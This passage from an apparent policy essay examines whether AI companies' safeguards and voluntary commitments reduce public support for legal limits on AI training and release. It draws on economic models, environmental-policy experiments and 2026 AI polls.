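Forestalling can hurt her if she overestimates the safeguards. If she believes they remove 40 percent of the risk but they actually remove 10 percent, she bears 9 units of harm and would have been better off with the limit. The break-even point is 20 percent. Forestalling can also hurt people who share the risk but have no say. Someone abroad who faces the same danger, but would bear none of the cost of the limit, would suffer 5 units of harm under the limit and 6 under the safeguards, even if the safeguards work as the company claims.

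Maxwell and colleagues also looked for forestalling in data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. That fits the theory, but members of conservation groups are also customers, neighbours and employees. They can put pressure on a firm without any prospect of a law. (Experimenters have since tested more directly whether voluntary programmes reduce the demand for law.)

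Whether firms or activists gain from self-regulation may depend on whether a regulator is active. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, built a model in which activists can boycott firms, firms can regulate themselves, and a government may regulate them. Without an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and this private pressure benefits activists and harms firms. With an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to avoid government regulation, which benefits firms and harms activists. Self-regulation saves the administrative cost of a law but also leads to delays.

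By this reasoning, the same filter could help campaigners for AI limits when Congress has no interest in the subject and hurt them when a licensing bill has a chance of passing. Egorov and Harstad note that their results fit a broad pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. This is weak support because the two regions differ in many other ways.

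Voluntary commitments do much better in the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Two developers race for a large prize. Working safely costs money and takes longer, while working unsafely risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything. Suppose unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent, developers choose safety by themselves. If it is below about 33 percent, they race and are jointly better off for it. Between those figures, they would be better off working safely, but competition drives them to race anyway.

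Punishing all unsafe work helps in the middle range of risk, but at low risk it suppresses useful innovation. Han and colleagues instead let each developer decide whether to join a mutual pledge to work safely. A developer that breaks the pledge can face a penalty that slows it down. One that refuses to pledge can take risks without penalty, but the others know it hasn't committed to safety. In the middle range, this produces more safety than punishment alone, and it doesn't suppress innovation at low risk.

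Two of the assumptions matter a lot for AI policy. First, the pledges carry penalties, so they are closer to contracts than to a safety framework that a company can rewrite. Second, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, which is why a one-in-four chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the public suffered too, racing would be worthwhile in fewer cases, and the argument against a general rule would be weaker.

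### Risk compensation

A safeguard can also change how much risk its owner takes. Economists call this *risk compensation*, or offsetting behaviour, and Sam Peltzman made it famous in 1975 with a study of American car safety rules. Drivers want to arrive quickly and unhurt, so when a device makes crashes less harmful, they may give up some of the added protection to drive faster. Peltzman concluded that they had given up nearly all of it, and that the rules had not reduced road deaths.

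The theory allows almost any result. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, explain that a driver with a new airbag could take the benefit as safety, speed, or some of each, and could even end up less safe than before. Engineers had estimated that early airbags would cut the probability of injury by 20 percent. Drivers would cancel that exactly if their behaviour made injuries 25 percent more likely. In general, if a device cuts the probability of injury by a fraction *s*, drivers' behaviour must multiply that probability by 1/(1 − *s*) to cancel the benefit, so a very good safety device is hard to offset completely. The same factor applies to alarm in the citizen model.

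Later tests of Peltzman's result produced different results. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but much less than the devices' direct benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Most such tests used national or regional totals, which don't show who bought the safer cars. Winston and colleagues point out that if careful drivers buy these cars first, researchers may attribute the effect of the drivers' caution to the safety devices.

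Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. Careful drivers were more likely to have airbags and antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues infer that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips, but they didn't observe anyone's speed. Only 32 of the 646 accidents in their sample involved even a possible injury, so they could easily have missed a one-fifth reduction in injuries.

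Racing drivers are a closer comparison to AI developers than ordinary drivers are, because they compete with one another. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. It estimated that the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The car studies make it plausible that people offset some of the benefit of safety measures, but doubtful that they offset all of it, except perhaps when they are racing.

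For a developer, compensation would mean using a safeguard as a reason to train or release a more dangerous model. In the three-channel example, filters reduced expected harm from 100 units to 33.5. If the developer feels reassured and moves to a model three times as dangerous in every channel, total expected harm rises to 100.5 units, about what it was before the filters. Only 10.5 units come through the service, where the public can see the filters working, while 90 come through published weights, theft and use inside the company.

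With filters, a limit that held the company to its old model would prevent 67 of these units. Without filters, the same limit would prevent nothing, because the company would have kept its old model anyway. Filters and training limits were substitutes in reducing risk when the company's conduct was fixed, but the two can be complements if filters encourage the company to move beyond its old model.

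Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which competing companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough makes safe systems cheaper to build. Systems would become safer if companies kept performance the same, but each company can now take more risk to beat its rivals, and together they may offset the entire safety gain. In an extreme case, systems become less safe than before the breakthrough, though Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind that result unlikely to hold in practice.

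Companies can't respond to better safeguards by increasing performance if they have no room to increase it. In the model, a company that cares little about safety already pushes performance as far as it practically can, so a safety breakthrough can only make its AI safer. A moderately cautious company still has room, and even a small safety improvement may tempt it to push performance further. Contrary to the usual expectation, the less cautious company may therefore make better use of a safety tool. A legal cap on capability would presumably work like the practical maximum, since companies could no longer turn better safeguards into more performance.

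An upstream limit can also work by making computing power more expensive, and then good safeguards may reverse its effect. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and let θ measure how quickly rising performance makes safety harder to achieve. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster are multiplied by 2 to the power (1 − θ)/2. The odds fall by about 29 percent when θ is 2 and rise by about 19 percent when θ is 0.5.

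Higher prices make all developers buy less. This increases safety in the first case and reduces it in the second, at least when the developers are identical. If safeguards keep up well as models improve, θ is low, and a tax on computing power could do harm because it would discourage spending on safety as well as performance. A direct cap on capability wouldn't have this side effect.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely, while a very large one makes it less likely, because a developer far ahead of the others can be careful without losing its lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from human players. Participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move.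 A filter that lets the leading company release sooner could therefore push its rivals to take more risk, even if the leader takes none.

### The assumptions that decide the direction

In the citizen model, safeguards always reduce support for a limit if people's fears, their view of the limit and the burden it puts on them all stay the same. This prediction follows directly from the model's formula, so it isn't evidence that crowding out happens. How far a real announcement changes those three things is still unknown, but researchers can measure it.

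Heading off a law with voluntary measures looks harmless when people know how well those measures work. That assumption is more plausible for pollution, where outsiders can sample air and water, than for AI. For instance, a count of blocked requests is a poor measure of how well a filter works. Citizens will probably misjudge how well AI safeguards work, and if they overestimate them, companies can avoid a law with safeguards that achieve less than the law would have.

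Risk compensation depends on whether companies have room to go further, which may differ between training and release. Good filters won't lead a company to train a stronger model if it already trains the strongest one it can, at least not soon. Safeguards can affect release, however. Classifiers clearly made the public release of Fable 5 possible, but that alone doesn't mean Anthropic accepted more risk, since it may have released the model only because the risk had fallen. How developers have used their safeguards has to be judged from their record.

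The models also imply different publicity strategies for a company that opposes limits. It has a political reason to install filters quietly if it expects news of them to frighten people into supporting a limit, and to advertise them if it expects the news to reassure people. So if companies understand the public well, announcements that increase support for limits should come mainly from companies that favour limits, and the most heavily publicised reassurance should come from companies that don't.

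## Experiments on policy support outside AI

To measure crowding out, researchers tell a randomly chosen group of people about a mild measure, then ask both that group and a group that wasn't told whether they support a stricter one. Because the groups are random, a difference in support too large to be luck is probably an effect of hearing about the mild measure. Most experiments similar to the AI case concern the environment. The mild measure is usually a voluntary programme or a gentle government policy, and the stricter one is a tax or a ban.

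### A cheap policy beside a costly one

Some of the largest drops in support appeared when people could choose a cheap policy as well as an expensive one. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) describes six studies that paired a tax with a *nudge*, a policy that steers people without forbidding anything or costing them much. In the main example, the tax was $40 per ton of carbon, and the nudge was a green default, under which electricity suppliers would enrol households in a renewable-energy plan and let them opt out.

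In the first study, 201 Americans imagined they were policymakers. When their only options were to pass the tax or do nothing, 70.3 percent passed it. When they could also pass the default, alone or together with the tax, 55 percent passed the tax. Because the sample was small, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 29 points.

A replication with 800 people found smaller drops. The default reduced support for the tax from 71.9 to 63.4 percent, and from 45.5 to 37.7 percent among people who had read that the tax would make heating, transport and other necessities more expensive. Neither drop was statistically significant by itself, but the effect across the whole sample was.

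Participants could have passed both policies, but some may have disliked passing two at once. To test this, the next study offered some of its 802 participants an unrelated nudge, a default that enrols workers in a pension. Support for the carbon tax was about 44 percent with or without the pension default, but the green default cut it from 45 to 26 percent. This drop was more than twice the drop in the previous study, although both studies described the tax in the same way, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

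The effect also appeared when people decided on each policy separately. In a study of 1,208 people, 60.9 percent backed the carbon tax if they decided on it first, and 42.5 percent if they had already decided on the green default. Support for expanding Social Security, the US state pension, fell almost as much, from 59.2 to 41 percent, when people had already decided on a pension default. Deciding on the taxes first didn't reduce support for the nudges, though. About 86 percent of people backed the green default whichever policy came first.

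Training in public policy made little difference. Among 641 graduates of a policy school, 76 percent backed the carbon tax when it came first and 59 percent when the default came first. Support for expanding Social Security fell from 64 to 54 percent, which was not quite significant. But both drops were significant among the 54 percent of graduates who had held a job that involved shaping policy. This group also believed that the defaults would achieve more than the taxes, which is wrong at least for carbon.

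### Stating what the mild measure can't do

The last of the six studies, with 757 people, tested two ways of preventing the drop. Support for the carbon tax was 70 percent when the tax came first and 60 percent when the default came first. A third group saw the default first but read that such defaults shift only some households, that household electricity causes a small part of carbon emissions, and that the policy would therefore achieve very little. In this group, 72 percent supported the tax. Support for the default hardly changed (79 percent, compared with 82 percent without the extra information).

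A fourth group read instead that the government could use carbon tax revenue to cut other taxes, and 73 percent backed the carbon tax. This is weaker evidence of a remedy because nobody saw the more attractive tax without seeing the default first. The message may have made the tax more popular whether or not the default had reduced support for it. The earlier message about necessities had changed support by 26 points both with and without the default on offer.

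In the citizen model, the message about the default lowers *s*, the share of the risk that people think the mild measure removes, while the message about revenue lowers *c*, the cost of the strict one. People who saw the default first rated the tax as slightly more effective than people who saw the tax first (3.1 against 2.8 out of 5), but fewer of them backed it. The drop in support was therefore mostly a menu effect, in which people were less willing to back the tax once an easier option was available.

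Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, reviewed this and related work and described crowding-out effects as often small. In one experiment she cites, these effects were strongest among people who thought voluntary energy savings had made enough progress towards climate goals. Asking people to save energy for the sake of the environment can raise their support for environmental policy, while asking them to save energy to save money can lower that support or leave it unchanged.

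Raimi also advises campaigners to promote actions that resemble the policy they want. She relies partly on a *meta-analysis*, a study that pools the results of many others, which found that people asked to take one green action became much more willing to take a second if the two were very similar. This seems to conflict with the pension result, where only the related nudge reduced support. But most of the research on similarity concerns pairs of personal habits, such as buying efficient light bulbs and then efficient appliances. People who have bought the bulbs may want to act consistently, whereas those who have just passed a climate policy may feel that it is time to address other issues.

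### When a whole industry joins

AI companies introduce many of their safeguards voluntarily, so experiments on self-regulation are closer to the AI case than experiments on government nudges. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz asked voters, activists and officials about six environmental issues.

One issue was whether the government should ban the sale of bluefin tuna. People first gave their opinion after reading a short argument on each side. They were then asked for their opinion again, supposing that all tuna companies had voluntarily agreed to stop fishing in 20 percent of the waters where bluefin live, or 40 percent for some respondents. They also answered a version in which only half the companies had agreed, and some people got these last two questions in the opposite order. The programmes on the other issues also came in a modest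 and a demanding form. For example, makers of insecticides that may harm bees either offered farmers free safety training, or offered the training and also refused to sell to farms whose crops attract bees.

Support fell sharply when the whole industry joined. The table gives the drop on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person answered questions about three issues, and each range covers the separate results for the first, second and third.

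| Group | People | All firms, demanding programme | All firms, modest programme | Half of firms, either programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | 20 to 21 | 13 to 16 | 1 to 3 |
| Signers of a climate petition | 1,722 | 17 to 19 | 10 to 13 | between a drop of 1 and a rise of 1 |
| Government officials | 923 | 11 to 12 | 7 to 10 | between a drop of 2 and a rise of 1 |

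Support also fell among 1,708 members of the public, and again in two experiments in 2018 with about 2,000 people each. As in the other groups, the drop was larger when all firms joined. Unlike activists, the public reacted about equally to modest and demanding programmes. An industry that wants to calm voters may therefore gain little by going beyond a modest programme.

A second survey, of 608 officials, varied the share of firms that joined. When 50 or 55 percent of firms took part, support for regulation fell by 4 points or less on each of the four issues. It fell by 2 to 7 points at 75 percent, 6 to 10 at 95 percent, and 11 to 15 when every firm joined. On average, support fell more between 95 and 100 percent participation than between 75 and 95 percent. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported crowding out "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". In the published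 article, they more cautiously describe the effect as strongest when every company joined.

The more cautious wording is probably right, because the near-zero results for half an industry partly reflect a contrast with the whole-industry scenario. Among Audubon supporters, reading that half the industry had joined lowered support by 3 to 6 points when that scenario came first, but did not change it when they had just read about the whole industry joining.

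Asking people the same question repeatedly could also have shown them what the researchers were looking for. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 by asking some participants only once, and found similar effects. A more serious limitation is that the questions required people to assume the companies had kept their word, whereas in real life people have to decide whether to believe them.

### Announcements from real companies

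Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and found that companies' announcements that they had adopted a practice could also raise support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's politics. One possible explanation is that the announcements drew attention to a problem. These results don't directly contradict the drop in support for a tuna ban, because a law requiring practices that companies have already adopted takes less extra effort to follow than a ban that goes far beyond what the industry already does.

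In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) tested real companies' claims on more than 2,800 Americans. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a label for companies' efforts on social problems. In the first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. The pledges improved people's view of the company's morals and credibility, but had no significant effect on support for laws requiring refundable deposits on bottles. They also didn't make people more likely to follow Coca-Cola's stated position for or against such a law.

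Kim and colleagues designed their second study to make crowding out more likely. They chose insecticides and bees, a less familiar issue on which earlier experiments had found the most crowding out, and gave all participants arguments against regulation. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about 3 points out of 100 compared with other participants and about 5 compared with their own earlier answers. The material also included a message from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, which may account for some of the rise.

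The change may have been so small because two beliefs affected support in opposite directions. People who read about Walmart thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought so supported regulation more. Those who read about Walmart also thought that the problem was already being solved, and people who thought that supported regulation less. Kim and colleagues didn't vary these beliefs at random, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

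A repeat of the insecticide experiment in which a whole industry joined found no significant change in support in the full sample. Among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points. This seriously challenges the earlier result, especially because the repeat used the issue on which crowding out had been strongest.

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019 about plastic packaging or car emissions. One group read only neutral text, a second read about companies' voluntary efforts, and a third read about those efforts along with an article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating what they do for the environment. Reading about the efforts alone did not significantly change support for compulsory reporting or direct regulation. Adding the accusation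 lowered belief in the efforts by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, but it barely changed support for direct regulation and raised support for compulsory reporting by only 0.16 points.

The effects were small on average but differed by political leaning. News of voluntary efforts lowered support for regulation among people on the left and raised it slightly, but not significantly, among people on the right. An accusation of greenwashing after the news was more likely to raise support on the right than on the left. People on the left already wanted regulation and perhaps already distrusted companies.

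Other Swiss evidence is less reassuring. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), which used a national referendum, found that companies' own initiatives could reduce demand for rules on their conduct in other countries. Voters have little chance to check what a company does abroad, which may make its assurances more persuasive.

### Technical fixes and green investments

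Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Like a filter on a deployed AI model, it could reduce harm without stopping the activity that causes it. Scientists have worried that news of it would weaken support for cutting emissions. In an experiment by Cherry and colleagues (2021), people voted on a carbon tax in a hypothetical referendum. *The Role of Responsibility and Behavior Change on Support for Climate Policies*, by Yagnaraman and Loewenstein, reports that learning about geoengineering increased support for the tax in that experiment.

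Yagnaraman and Loewenstein expected to find the same increase, and thought they could reverse it by pointing out that geoengineering would require nothing of ordinary citizens. But in experiments with 999 and 1,004 people, a geoengineering policy didn't change support for a carbon tax, however they described it. In a third experiment, with 902 people, a green-energy nudge again lowered support for the tax. The difference suggests that the kind of mild measure matters, though the nudge result isn't an independent replication, because Loewenstein also worked on the original nudge studies. Raimi, however, cites work in which geoengineering did reduce support for emissions cuts, and in which telling people that it couldn't solve climate change alone weakened or removed the effect.

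Geoengineering sounds alarming, so it may not reassure people the way a green default does. A government that is considering dimming the sun must think climate change is very serious. In the citizen model, this would raise *R*, the perceived risk, and could cancel out any confidence in the fix.

Most of these experiments record only what people say they would support. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?*, used real money. Just before Switzerland voted on a climate law, they asked 2,051 people to put 1,000 Swiss francs into one of two funds, and made the investment real for ten of them. Of the people who were told that one fund was climate-friendly, 76 percent chose it, compared with 30 percent of those who saw only its financial details.

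Participants could then donate part of their payout to the campaign for the law or the campaign against it. After subtracting donations to the opponents, those who had been able to choose a climate fund gave an average of 35.1 francs in favour, and the others gave 31.2. The difference wasn't significant. The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), adds a British experiment with similar results and concludes that the estimates rule out crowding out and suggest a modest increase in support.

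People invest in a green fund themselves, so doing it may strengthen their sense that they care about the climate. Users take no such part when a company installs a filter. The Swiss result is therefore good evidence against the idea that any easy substitute weakens political will, but it is less informative about corporate safeguards.

### Why the results differ

The drops after the green default and the tuna agreement were large, and in both cases people could take the mild measure for granted. They were choosing the green default as government policy, and in the tuna case they were told to suppose that the companies had acted. The Swiss survey about plastic and cars, by contrast, described what companies said they were doing. People who read this gave the companies more credit for trying but didn't rate their efforts as more effective. News of a safeguard gives people no reason to drop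 their support for a law if it doesn't convince them that the safeguard works.

This doesn't explain why Kim and colleagues found almost no crowding out when they repeated the experiment on an entire industry, using the same kind of supposition. By then, people may have heard so many corporate promises that even an imagined one no longer impressed them, but no experiment has tested that. The original effect may also have been unusually large.

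The gap between the mild policy and the stricter one probably matters too. When companies already keep hens out of cages, a law requiring it looks feasible and costs those companies nothing extra. A ban on bluefin tuna would still be very costly to an industry that had closed a fifth of its fishing grounds, and people could easily see that closure as a reasonable compromise. But Walmart's efforts slightly raised support for regulation even though two of the three rules in that study were bans, so the gap can't be the whole explanation either.

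The number of firms is easier to interpret because Malhotra and colleagues varied it within one experiment. People can still see a reason for a law if some companies refuse to join, because it would make those companies comply. That reason disappears once every company has joined. Studies of a single company, such as Walmart or Coca-Cola, were therefore less likely to find crowding out.

The studies also measured support differently. The nudge studies counted how many people would pass a tax, while most of the company studies averaged people's ratings of a law. Someone barely in favour can switch to "no" after a tiny change of mind, so a 15-point drop in the share of people who say yes may reflect a smaller change in opinion than a 15-point drop in an average rating.

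### What carries over to AI

These experiments suggest that a filter or usage policy announced by one AI company would change public support for limits on training and release by a few points at most, in either direction. An agreement among all the leading companies could have a much larger effect. AI companies differ widely in how well they protect their models, but voters react to how much of the industry they think is taking part. Someone who has heard of only three AI companies may think that a pledge by those three covers the industry.

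The type of law matters at least as much. Cage-free eggs are a good parallel for a law requiring every company to install filters like Anthropic's. Voluntary filters could well increase support for such a law by showing that it is practical. A limit on training is more like the tuna ban, since it would restrict companies far more than the safeguards they have adopted. In a poll about "AI regulation" in general, support could therefore rise because people want compulsory filters, even while support for a training limit falls.

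People may also see filters and training limits as answers to different problems. The pension default had no effect on support for a carbon tax because it was unrelated to the climate. If voters associate filters with hackers, and training limits with companies losing control of their models, filters may have just as little effect on support for the limits. If they think of both as "AI safety", filters could reduce that support, as the green default did for the carbon tax.

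A carbon tax also visibly costs voters money, whereas companies would bear most of the burden of a training limit. An easier alternative to a training limit could therefore be less tempting. There is little evidence for this, however. People who read that the carbon tax would be painful didn't react more strongly to the default than others did.

The message that restored support for the carbon tax told people that the default wouldn't work on everyone and that most emissions came from elsewhere. A similar message about AI filters would explain that determined experts can sometimes get past them, and that filters do nothing about stolen weights or a model misbehaving inside the company. Companies already admit the first point fairly often. Voters who hear only that may conclude that the answer is a better filter, so the second point is probably more important for building support for upstream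 limits. If the carbon result carries over, explaining both points would do little to reduce support for filters.

Reports that someone has broken a filter may not have the same effect. Learning about the default's limits raised support for the carbon tax by 11 points. Accusing Swiss companies of greenwashing hardly raised support for regulation, even though each message lowered confidence in the mild measure it criticized. The likely reason is that news of the Swiss companies' efforts hadn't reduced average support, so there was no lost support to restore. If so, a successful jailbreak would restore support for limits mainly among people whom the filter had reassured.

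None of these experiments followed people long enough to show what happens after months of using a product with visible safeguards. Most participants read a few paragraphs and answered within minutes. Someone who sees a chatbot refuse requests every week might become more aware of the danger, or might stop noticing the refusals.

The results for officials are a weak guide to what Congress would do. Fewer than one in ten of the officials Malhotra and colleagues invited completed either survey, and about four-fifths of those who did worked in local government. In the second survey, which varied the share of firms, only about 36 people held federal positions. They answered in private about tuna, cars, insecticides and plastic, and had no lobbyists, party leaders or election to consider.

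## What surveys show about AI

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American polling and research group, asked likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative was compulsory guardrails, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the guardrails. Support for the carbon tax also fell when people could choose a green default, but by much less. The poll is probably the best single piece of AI polling evidence for the claim that safeguards reduce support for limits on training and release, but the same results could appear even if no voter changed their view of the ban.

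### One ban against two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 people on June 10 and 11, starting the day after Anthropic released Fable 5. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of the policy options. One option, a ban, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until further research proved them safe. Under the guardrails option, companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Under the no-regulation option, the users of a model would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and its makers would face no extra rules.

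The institute asked a parallel set of questions about new data centres in the respondent's community.

| More popular option | Less popular option | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | No regulation | 78 to 8 | 14 |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63 to 17 | 19 |
| Guardrails | Ban on more powerful AI | 66 to 21 | 13 |
| Data centres with AI guardrails | Data centres without AI rules | 73 to 6 | 20 |
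| No new data centres | Data centres without AI rules | 57 to 21 | 22 |
| Data centres with AI guardrails | No new data centres | 47 to 38 | 15 |

The respondents came from online panels that people join by choice. The institute weighted their answers to match the electorate on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points. That margin accounts for chance in drawing a sample, but not for the possibility that people who join survey panels think differently about AI, so the exact percentages are less certain than it suggests. Still, neither source of error could plausibly produce a gap of 42 points. Support for the ban fell by about two-thirds in every political group, from 73 to 26 percent among Democrats, from 56 to 18 percent among Republicans and from 60 to 19 percent among independents.

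### Why this doesn't prove crowding out

A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation and guardrails over the ban, without changing her opinion of the ban. This is a menu effect, and an electorate made up entirely of people with fixed rankings could have produced the institute's results.

Suppose that voters divide as follows:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of voters |
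|---|---|
| Guardrails, ban, no regulation | 49% |
| Ban, guardrails, no regulation | 21% |
| Guardrails, no regulation, ban | 9% |
| No regulation, guardrails, ban | 8% |
| Unsure about all three | 13% |

Suppose also that a seventh of the largest group, 7 percent of all voters, prefer guardrails but can't decide between the ban and no regulation. The ban then beats no regulation by 63 to 17 and loses to guardrails by 66 to 21, exactly as in the survey. Guardrails beat no regulation by 79 to 8, one point away from the survey result. These shares are invented, and other mixtures would fit too, but they show that the results could occur without anyone changing their mind.

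These results don't rule out crowding out either. The toplines list no split samples for these questions, so the same people apparently answered all of them. If so, at least 42 percent of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. Some of them may have decided, after reading about the guardrails, that the danger would be under control and a ban was unnecessary, which would be crowding out. To detect it, the institute would have had to ask about the ban by itself, with and without a mention of guardrails.

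If voters simply prefer guardrails to a ban, support for the ban should return to about 63 percent whenever guardrails are not an option, for example because Congress has rejected them. But if reading about guardrails has reassured voters, support could stay low even then.

In its report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute interprets the 63 percent support for a ban as mainly a rejection of having no rules. This may be right for many of the people who later switched away from the ban, but it can't fully explain the 21 percent who preferred a ban even to guardrails. Voters who rank the ban second may also still want it quite strongly.

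The wording also favoured guardrails. Congress could pass a ban and guardrails together, but respondents had to pick one. In the carbon-tax experiments, where people could pass both policies, support for the tax never fell by more than about 19 points. The forced choice probably accounts for some of the difference. Respondents also read that the guardrails would have to prevent AI from evading human control, and that danger is a main reason for wanting a ban. Respondents who believed this were comparing a ban with a milder policy that, unlike chatbot filters, dealt with the same danger.

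The options of guardrails, a ban and no regulation also described only the policies and mentioned no drawbacks, even though the institute's report describes its central questions as including the counterarguments. Several of its other questions do give arguments on both sides. Arguments about lost medical advances or competition with China might have reduced support for the ban, for guardrails or for both.

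### Data centres

In the survey reported in AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, opposition to new local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative to a ban changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with guardrails. The ban was worded identically in both questions. The title describes this result fairly, but the text claims that guardrails make opposition fall. The drop could also occur without any change in voters' preferences. A voter who would accept a regulated data centre, but would rather have none than an unregulated one, would oppose data centres in the first question and accept them in the second.

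The press release also overstates the result. It refers to majority support for data centres with guardrails, but support was 47 percent. It reports that 72 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans would accept such a data centre, but those figures come from a question in which the only alternative was a data centre without rules. When respondents could choose to keep data centres out, Democrats split 44 to 44, and Republicans favoured the regulated data centre by 54 to 29.

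The AI Policy Institute campaigns on AI policy, so it has a stake in how people read its polls. In *New Polling*, it describes itself as a policy and research firm that educates policymakers and the public about an urgent need. This stake is a reason to rely on the poll questions rather than the headlines, but not to dismiss the figures, which the institute published with the full wording.

Support for a ban on local data centres is also an imperfect measure of support for upstream limits. Such a ban could limit training by reducing the computing power available, but people may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, which AI guardrails don't address. This could be why the data-centre ban lost only a third of its support while the ban on more powerful AI lost two-thirds. The guardrails in the data-centre questions also included job protections, such as retraining for workers,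 so some respondents may have accepted a data centre because of these protections rather than any safeguard on AI.

### Guardrails that the law requires

The 66 percent of voters who preferred guardrails to a ban were asking the government to act, because the guardrails in the survey were compulsory. The result doesn't show that these voters would be satisfied with what companies do voluntarily.

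Most voters probably wouldn't be satisfied with safeguards that companies adopt voluntarily. In the same survey, 65 percent preferred to require companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, while 22 percent preferred to keep review voluntary. Voters also preferred a formal review process to relying mostly on companies to test their own models, by 68 to 20 percent, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62 to 24 percent. Only half of voters under 35 preferred required review to voluntary review.

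These results make it unlikely that company safeguards have satisfied most voters, though demand for compulsory review might have been higher still without them.

People may care less about who writes the rules than these lopsided results suggest. In the experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between two proposals at a time in December 2025. The experiment randomly varied each proposal's aim (safety or innovation), source (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international). Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a safety proposal than an innovation proposal, but only about 3 points more likely to choose a government proposal than a company proposal. If these effects are additive, people would usually choose safety rules written by companies over innovation rules written by governments.

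Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government to technology firms, while those in Brazil slightly preferred firms and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Across the seven countries, respondents preferred government for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace.

This leaves more room for crowding out than the American poll does. An industry that persuaded people its own rules were really about safety might satisfy many who say they want government to be in charge. The experiment didn't test that, because none of the proposals was a pause, a licence or any other specific limit. Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale, so choosing one proposal over another did not mean opposing the other. The same may be true of American voters who chose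 guardrails over a ban.

### Support for limits when nobody has to choose

Upstream limits get much more support when surveys don't make people choose between them and other measures. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, and 8 percent disagreed. At least 48 percent of voters must have both agreed with this statement and preferred guardrails to the ban. These voters evidently didn't see guardrails as a reason to let companies build whatever they like.

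Eighty-six percent also agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", which is a downstream safeguard if it shuts down a model in use. At least 68 percent therefore agreed with both the off switch and the wait for proof of control. Most voters seem to want protection at both stages, at least when they don't have to give anything up for it.

Support for a real law would probably be lower than 82 percent. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements, especially on subjects they haven't thought about much, and they saw no argument against this one. The statement was also only about what companies should do, so a voter who trusts companies to wait voluntarily could agree with it and still oppose a ban.

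The polling company Verasight asked about specific powers a week later, while the export controls on Fable 5 were in force. On June 18 and 19, it surveyed 1,690 American adults recruited partly by random sampling of addresses and phone numbers, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80 percent would give the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) also shows that 89 percent wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before deployment.

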